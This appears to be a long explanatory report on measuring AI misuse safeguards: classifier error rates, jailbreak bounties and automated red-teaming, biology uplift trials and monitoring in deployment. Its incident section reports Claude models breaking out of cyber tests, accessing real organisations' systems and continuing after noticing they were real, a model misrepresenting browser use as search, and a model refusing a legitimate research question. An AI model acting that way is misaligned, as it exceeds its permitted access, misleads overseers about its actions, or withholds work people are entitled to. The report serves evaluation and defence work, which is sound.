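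The 0.05 percent refusal rate is based on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, during which the classifiers ran in the background. Anthropic's article *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent in the original paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The article also calls 0.05 percent the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries. This error hardly changes the figure when dangerous requests are rare. If 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, at most 2 percent of these refusals can be correct.

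No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours, but this doesn't prove that none exists. According to a footnote in the paper, participants had also found none in the two-stage design, in nearly three times as many attempts. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic has since automated much of the search. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* describes an October 2026 comparison across eight bounty challenges and three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

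In November the company named the system Anvil and published more detail. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, people in one of the biology bounties had worked for 430 hours over seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's results suggest that much of the classifier's apparent strength on the remaining four questions came from the limits of that search. Anvil also gives developers a better test for the next classifier, though attackers may build similar tools.

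### Reference labels and unseen traffic

Some accuracy figures measure how well one classifier agrees with another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse right after replying. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

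These percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier. Suppose that classifier catches only half of all dangerous conversations, and self-assessment flags 78 percent of that half. Self-assessment might flag none of the other half or all of it, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from 39 to 89 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so those methods have gaps. If the researchers used the same stronger classifier to identify false alarms, some of those alarms may have been correct.

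A classifier also can't flag conversations it isn't run on. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had left its biological classifiers off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The company wrote that its earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

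If a share *u* of dangerous requests takes a route with no classifier, the miss rate for the whole system is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

If a classifier misses 5 percent of the dangerous requests it screens, and 1 percent of all dangerous requests arrive by a route it doesn't screen, about 6 percent get through. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1 percent still lets 1.1 percent through, nearly all of it by the unscreened route. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to seek a weapon, so the 133 million unfiltered chats may not include many dangerous ones. Still, no accuracy figure for the classifier could have revealed the gap.

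### Correcting a measured rate

Developers can also use a classifier as a measuring instrument, to estimate how common dangerous requests are. The share it flags is not the answer, because some flags are false and some dangerous requests go unflagged. Two terms from medicine are useful here. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. The share of requests that the classifier flags is

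observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a classifier flags 0.30 percent of traffic and has a sensitivity of 80 percent. If its specificity is 99.8 percent, the estimated true rate is 0.125 percent, or 12,500 dangerous requests a day for the assistant. If its specificity is 99.7 percent, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 99.6 percent the formula gives a negative number, which means at least one of the inputs is wrong or chance has affected the sample.

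Sensitivity matters much less in this example. At a specificity of 99.8 percent, lowering the sensitivity from 80 to 60 percent raises the estimate only from 0.125 to 0.167 percent. A developer who uses the formula therefore needs to know the false alarm rate very precisely. Measuring a rate of about 0.25 percent to within 0.02 percentage points takes around 240,000 independent requests confirmed to be harmless. When dangerous requests are as rare as 1 in 100,000, it is usually better to have people check a sample of the flags and multiply the total number of flags by the share that are correct. This estimates how many dangerous requests the classifier caught, but not how many it missed.

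The same correction works for the judges in red-team tests, where the rates are higher and the formula is less fragile. In the earlier example, the judge measured attack success rates of 46 percent for system A and 60 percent for system B. Its sensitivity was 76 percent on A and 90 percent on B, and its specificity was 84 percent on A and 70 percent on B. The corrected rate for A is (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.84 − 1), or 0.30 / 0.60, which is 50 percent. The corrected rate for B is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), which is also 50 percent. This is the true rate for both systems.

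In both uses, the error rates must come from material similar to what is being measured. If attackers learn to evade a classifier, its sensitivity falls and it flags fewer attacks. A developer who still uses the old sensitivity in the formula will conclude that attacks have become rarer.

### The harm behind a flag

Even perfect error rates wouldn't establish how much harm a classifier prevents. The assistant's classifier stops 95 dangerous requests a day. Its accuracy report would be the same whether all 95 came from curious people who would never have acted on the answers, or one came from somebody who had the materials and lacked only that answer. Some of the people it stops may also get the answer elsewhere.

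Misses also vary in how much they help an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 49 percent when they used one jailbreak and 32.3 percent when they used another. Someone who gets past a filter may therefore receive worse advice than the model could otherwise give. But the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

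False alarms can also cause harm. For example, one of the 50,000 harmless requests that the assistant's classifier flags each day may come from a hospital pharmacist looking up how to treat a poisoning.

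## Controlled uplift trials

Researchers run uplift trials to measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it. The accuracy report for a safeguard classifier can't establish what the people it blocked would have managed without the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also used "uplift" for improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human participants involved.

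### Random assignment and the estimand

Comparing people who choose to use an AI system with people who don't can be badly misleading. Suppose 200 people each try to write a convincing message impersonating a bank. Half are good writers, who succeed 80 percent of the time, and half are poor writers, who succeed 20 percent. Using the system doesn't change either rate. If 75 of the good writers and 25 of the poor ones choose to use it, its users will succeed 65 percent of the time and everyone else 35 percent, so the system will appear to nearly double the success rate.

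Assigning each person to a group by coin toss solves this problem. Each group then gets about 50 good writers and 50 poor ones, and both groups succeed about half the time. Random assignment also tends to balance traits that nobody thought to measure, such as patience. The groups can still differ by luck, but researchers can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

The trial estimates an average effect:

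average effect = success rate if everyone had the system − success rate if nobody had it.

Because chance alone decided who went into which group, each group's success rate is a fair estimate of the rate for everyone.

A randomised trial can still give misleading results if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, people in different groups help each other, or the developer updates the model halfway through. The guidelines classify these as threats to internal validity, the first requirement for a causal claim. They also require construct validity (the test measures the ability in question rather than something easier to score), external validity (the result applies to the people and settings the claim covers) and enough data to support the conclusion. Researchers should also publish enough detail for others to check the work, including the exact model versions.

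The guidelines recommend treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. The estimand therefore has at least four parts:

- The system: which models and versions, with which tools, and with safeguards on or off.
- The people: how skilled they are at the task and at using AI.
- The task: what counts as success, and how long people have.
- The comparison: what the other group can use instead.

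### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

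The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Two other tasks tested handling small amounts of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. They worked in 39 sessions of four hours and could try each task as often as they liked.

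The trial had several strengths. Active Site registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. After the trial ended, but before learning who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for the virus task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Four people in the internet group later reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

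Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The rates for the core tasks come from only nine successes, four with AI and five without. The risk ratio (the rate with AI divided by the rate without) is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

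Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence that AI helped than a registered result would be. But it uses far more of the data, so it is probably the better guide to the size of any effect.

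The strongest evidence that AI helped is people's partial progress through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached every step except the last one in assembling DNA. For each task, they estimated a probability between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped people get further. People with AI also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average.

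Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded in growing cells. This difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large less than 5 percent of the time. But the people who keep attending may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances. When everyone was included, the difference narrowly missed significance. Hong and colleagues also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a single significant result less surprising.

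The trial tested the models without safety classifiers, so it measured how much help novices could get from the models rather than from the deployed systems, which might have blocked some of their questions. This was a sensible way to study what happens if safeguards fail, but it means the low success rate is not evidence that the safeguards work.

### No significant difference and no effect

A trial that finds no significant difference may have had little chance of finding one. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Active Site planned for a success rate of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. About 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected.

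The smallest increase that a trial with *n* people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

*b* − *a* = (1.64 + 0.84) × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*],

where *a* is the success rate without AI and *b* is the rate with it. The 1.64 sets the usual 5 percent limit on false positives for a test that looks only for improvement, and the 0.84 provides the 80 percent chance of detection. With *a* at 6.6 percent and 76 people in each group, the two sides are equal when *b* is about 20 percent. AI would have had to triple the success rate for the trial to detect it reliably.

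Hong and colleagues give similar figures, calculating that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17 percent). Active Site would have needed around 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

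The trial was still informative, because many experts had expected far more people to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts to predict the results. The median predictions were success rates of 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. Although the trial was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate, it was large enough to refute the prediction for the AI group. If that group's true success rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among its 77 people would have been about one in a million.

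*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends replacing "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then test whether the results rule it out. The paper's example of such an effect is a fivefold increase. The upper end of Active Site's interval is 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase for these people and tasks, but not against a doubling. Active Site concluded that the models probably didn't have a large effect, which is about the strongest conclusion the main result supports.

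Researchers disagree about how strict these tests should be. The trial guidelines recommend claiming a new causal effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 0.5 percent of the time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* keeps the usual 5 percent limit but recommends a 95 percent chance of detecting a dangerous effect, because missing one is worse than a false alarm. Under the stricter limit, Active Site's trial could reliably have detected only a rise to about 26 percent or more. The 0.5 percent limit makes sense for a scientist claiming that AI improves laboratory skill, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether to release a model, because a small trial would nearly always find no statistically significant effect.

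Earlier trials were smaller or less realistic. In 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Participants wrote answers to questions about creating a biological threat and did no laboratory work. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

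*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested practical laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory had three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, as did one of the five with only the internet. Even if ChatGPT had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would have occurred about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but it describes only one additional success in that group, which would make the total two.

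Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future trials should focus on describing how AI helps people rather than on statistical significance. They also suggested choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, which is good advice only if a fair number of people can complete them with AI. In Active Site's trial, too few people in either group completed the core tasks to allow a comparison.

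### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

In February 2026, the same month as Active Site's results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The study tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could do entirely on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet.

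The participants used models that were current in mid-2025, with their safeguards in place, so the study came closer to testing deployed systems than Active Site's trial did. However, participants reached the models through a special tool rather than the companies' own websites. Of the participants, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

The design was weaker. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between AI and no AI from one problem to the next. This controls for differences between people, but the order was fixed rather than random. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who could program, to work with or without AI on about one longer task each. Nobody was blind to the condition, so people may have tried harder when they expected to do well. This is hard to avoid because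 there is no placebo for a chatbot. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. This makes it harder to tell whether AI raised novices to the level of experts or only to the level of experts under time pressure.

The headline ratio of 4.16 also sounds larger than the change in what people could do. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the overall accuracy as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so most answers were still wrong. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, and rounding alone can't explain the difference. The published figure may be a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer), which would fit the two rates. Accuracy without AI was low partly because several of the tests gave credit only for picking out every true statement in a list, and when the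 starting rate is low, even a modest improvement produces a large ratio.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also proposes a ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, performance with AI divided by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper suggests treating this as a sign that AI has given people a wholly new ability. That would be premature in a small trial. If none of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been about 4 percent, by the rule of three. Researchers should report both success rates along with the ratio, because a rise from 10 to 50 percent gives the same ratio as a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

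Perhaps most importantly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. A trial that only compares people with and without AI would not show this, which is why *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing the AI system by itself as a third condition. If a model does better alone, its users are either failing to get its best answers or overruling them. Uplift could then grow even if the model does not improve, as people learn to use it better or leave more of the work to it.

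### How both results can be true

Active Site's interval ends at 2.62 and the other study's begins at 2.63, but they describe different quantities. Active Site measured completion of a long piece of practical work, while the other study measured the accuracy of answers.

People in Active Site's internet group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so they had many chances to find out what they needed, and 55 percent of them succeeded in growing cells. Even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by no more than 1.8. On tests where people without AI get 5 percent right, help could in principle multiply the rate by 20.

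On a computer-based test, a model can also do the whole task while its user passes on the answer, but in a laboratory the user has to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things that are hard to describe. The models could interpret photographs, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded one. Over the trial, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

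*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, scoring, safeguards and time limits. A proper test would give similar people both kinds of task with the same models. Active Site's results are also a reason for doubt. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

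### Wrong advice and newer models

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to look more closely at that step. Their analysis was a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

Many failures in the AI group that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill involved the wrong DNA or the wrong method. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials for assembling DNA requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four others used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 successes are 41 percent of those 29, compared with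 21 percent of the 56.

In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice, including on choices like these. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A future trial might therefore find more uplift, even if novices have no more practical skill than they did in 2025.

If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, a rough calculation suggests that about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with the right pieces and method. Only another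 trial with newer models can settle how much difference better advice would make.

The reanalysis is also relevant to how long a trial's result stays valid. A finding that AI gave people little help is about the models tested, so it becomes less reassuring with each more capable release. A finding that AI helped a great deal lasts longer, because newer models are unlikely to be less useful unless developers add safeguards. Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by November there was evidence that newer models no longer made the tested models' most damaging mistakes. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence about today's models needs a separate reason to think that these models would help no more than the ones tested.

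The internet group's success rate should remain useful for longer because it depends on how hard the work is for novices. One of the trial's authors, in a post for METR (2026), counts this baseline among the trial's main achievements because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do.

The same author reports that four frontier models came out while the trial was running, and proposes running large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests in between. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but much of that work went into designing tasks that later trials could reuse. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result. It wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

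*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests keeping up more cheaply by using past trials to work out how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting uplift for each new model. That would need results from many comparable trials, which don't exist yet. Active Site's trial also gives reason not to rely on such predictions too soon. The researchers chose the models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores were a poor guide to how much the models would help.

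### The choice of baseline

Both February studies compared AI with the internet alone, so they measured how much AI as a whole adds to older tools, not how much one new model adds.

Suppose novices write a convincing fraudulent message 10 percent of the time with the internet alone, 30 percent with last year's version of the assistant, 34 percent with the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) and 36 percent with the new version. The new version then adds 26 percentage points over the internet alone, 6 over last year's version and 2 over the open-weight model, and all three figures are correct. If the developer's filters reduce the success rate with the new version to 20 percent, the deployed system still adds 10 points over the internet alone but helps a fraudster less than the open-weight model does.

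METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the baseline. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison helps show what the newer model adds, but comparing each release only with the last can hide a large total increase, as it can with marginal risk.

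An open-weight baseline is harder to dismiss, because these models remain available whatever companies decide. A small test suggests that they can be close to the best closed models on some questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which a molecular biologist scored several models' answers to the same legitimate research question about preparing medical samples. Two open-weight models got 85 percent and Claude Opus 5 got 75 percent, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one judge can't establish that open models are as good in general, but the refusal illustrates how a deployed system can offer less help than an open-weight model even if the model behind it is more capable.

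The right baseline depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger from novices needs the internet-only comparison. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what people could do with the models they already have, including open-weight ones. Researchers can include all of these comparisons in one trial, and METR's post on the Active Site trial notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

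The internet-only baseline is also becoming artificial. To create it, Active Site had to block the AI summaries that ordinary users now see in search results without asking for them.

### What trials leave out

Uplift trials recruit volunteers for harmless tasks. Active Site paid its participants and gave them a working laboratory and materials. A criminal would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and AI might or might not help with that. Participants also did the core tasks separately and never had to combine the results into a finished product. But a determined person could spend much longer than eight weeks. The 5.2 percent success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate a real attacker's chance of success.

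A trial measures how often people succeed if they try, but not how many people try. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt a dangerous project without AI and 6 percent of them would succeed. If AI encourages another 100 to attempt it and leaves the success rate at 6 percent, successes rise from 6 to 12 a year, but even a perfectly run trial would show no uplift. AI could also reduce the number of attempts, for example by refusing to help or by making the difficulties clear at the start.

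Evidence about skilled attackers is another gap. Active Site's trial tested only novices, and METR warns in its post that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and realistic tasks are more dangerous. Yet experts may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. The results of OpenAI's 2024 trial suggested this but were not conclusive.

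Finally, no trial measures real harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3 percent. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, their median answer rose to 0.7 percent. They expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. That judgement depends on many things the trial didn't test.

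## Observation of systems in use

Observing a system in use removes the need to guess what its users will ask, as testers must do before release. If the developer of the imaginary assistant examines a random sample of one million real replies and finds three fraudulent messages, it can estimate the rate in deployment, including the effects of filters, account rules and users. The estimate is rough, since the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 9 per million, but it requires no assumption about how closely a test resembles ordinary traffic.

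Evidence from observing systems in use comes late. If a system writes 30 fraudulent messages a day and its developer takes a week to notice, about 210 will have gone out by then. Outsiders also rarely see this evidence. Researchers at OpenAI acknowledge that the most informative evidence about leading models often depends on data that only the models' developers hold, because users' conversations are private. A count of incidents also includes only those that somebody detects, and the victim of a fraud may never learn whether a chatbot wrote the message.

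### Incident reports

An incident report describes something that went wrong, usually without a count of the times it could have gone wrong and didn't. Like a crash report or a red-team finding, it is evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database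 of real records and continued after recognising that the system was real. An internal research model stopped when it realised the same thing.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says was intentional. The incidents show that these models can attack real systems, and sometimes will, when they have an opening and no safeguards. They don't establish that a customer's copy of Claude would do so. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible, but the incidents didn't test that claim.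 Repeating the same tasks in a sealed environment with the safeguards on would test it.

Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the July search covered 141,006 test runs, or about one incident for every 47,000 runs. This rate may be too low for runs with internet access, because the search covered runs in which Claude only might have had access, and a model without access can't break into anything.

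Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the company later found in transcripts that the first search had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no others of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, but the rate at which models with internet access attack real systems can't be calculated, because nobody has published how many runs had access.

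The larger search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The process found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small positive control. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident would be.

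Two of the three organisations in the July report hadn't detected the activity themselves. Without Anthropic's search, there might have been no report. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer. A company that never looked would have nothing to disclose, so comparing companies by their number of disclosed incidents would be unfair to those that search hardest.

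Developers also learn from milder incidents what to test for next. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. The company considers these much less severe than the break-ins.

### Measured prevalence

A developer can estimate how often something happens by sampling ordinary conversations and using a classifier to count the relevant ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress. Clinicians reviewed the company's definitions of these signs. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as cited by Raicu. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

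| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

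OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. Correcting for classifier error shows why. Suppose 0.07 percent of users were flagged for psychosis or mania, and the classifier catches 80 percent of real cases. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other users, the true number is about 600,000 people a week. If it wrongly flags 5 in 10,000, the true number is about 200,000. In both cases, the classifier is right about at least 99.95 percent of unaffected users. OpenAI's announcement didn't include the classifier's error rates, so readers can't tell how far off the published number might be.

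Counting users instead of messages makes false alarms matter more. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, it will wrongly flag about 0.05 percent of users who send 50 messages in a week. That is most of the reported 0.07 percent of users, even though the error rate per message is only a tenth of the reported rate of 0.01 percent for messages. The calculation assumes that OpenAI counts a user after one flagged message, which may not be true.

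OpenAI also cautions that later measurements may not be comparable, because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. If the figure rose to 0.10 percent next year, the cause could be more distress, a larger share of vulnerable users or a more sensitive classifier. Running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations would at least separate the classifier's effect from the other two.

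None of the percentages is an estimate of harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people in any large population have these symptoms, and some of them use chatbots. The share of users with symptoms could be the same whether ChatGPT made their condition worse, made it better or had no effect.

### How well tests have predicted later behaviour

OpenAI's announcement also allows a rough comparison between tests and live use. OpenAI had just updated GPT-5 and compared the new version's replies with the old version's in both settings.

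| Kind of conversation | Inadequate replies in tests, old → new | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of all three changes but overstated two of the improvements. The error rates measured in the tests are less useful as predictions, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations and says the rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The classifiers that measured the reductions in live traffic may also have made errors.

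*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, reports a more systematic comparison. The researchers took a random sample of users' conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader checked the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes.

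OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares a simulation of deployment with one of the company's existing tests, which consists of real prompts that had previously produced bad replies. The paper describes the existing test as one that OpenAI uses in launch decisions. Where the rate of a behaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the existing test predicted the direction in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance, and the simulation did so in 12. With so few cases, the existing test's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25 to 81 percent, but this is still a poor record for evidence that informs releases.

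For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its prediction was closer to the actual rate for only 11 of 20 behaviours. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11. Developers most need to predict these larger changes, but they can't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

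The simulation's estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. At those rates, the imaginary assistant would have a predicted 170 cases a day and an actual 3,520.

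Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live systems, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This somewhat eases the worry that users change their requests when a new model arrives, though the models in the study were fairly similar. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed between one model and the next, so comparing one week before a release with one week after could be misleading.

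Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that either is correct, because the same grader produced both. If the grader misses half the deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. The study also left out business accounts, API traffic and people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so it may well have missed careful criminals.

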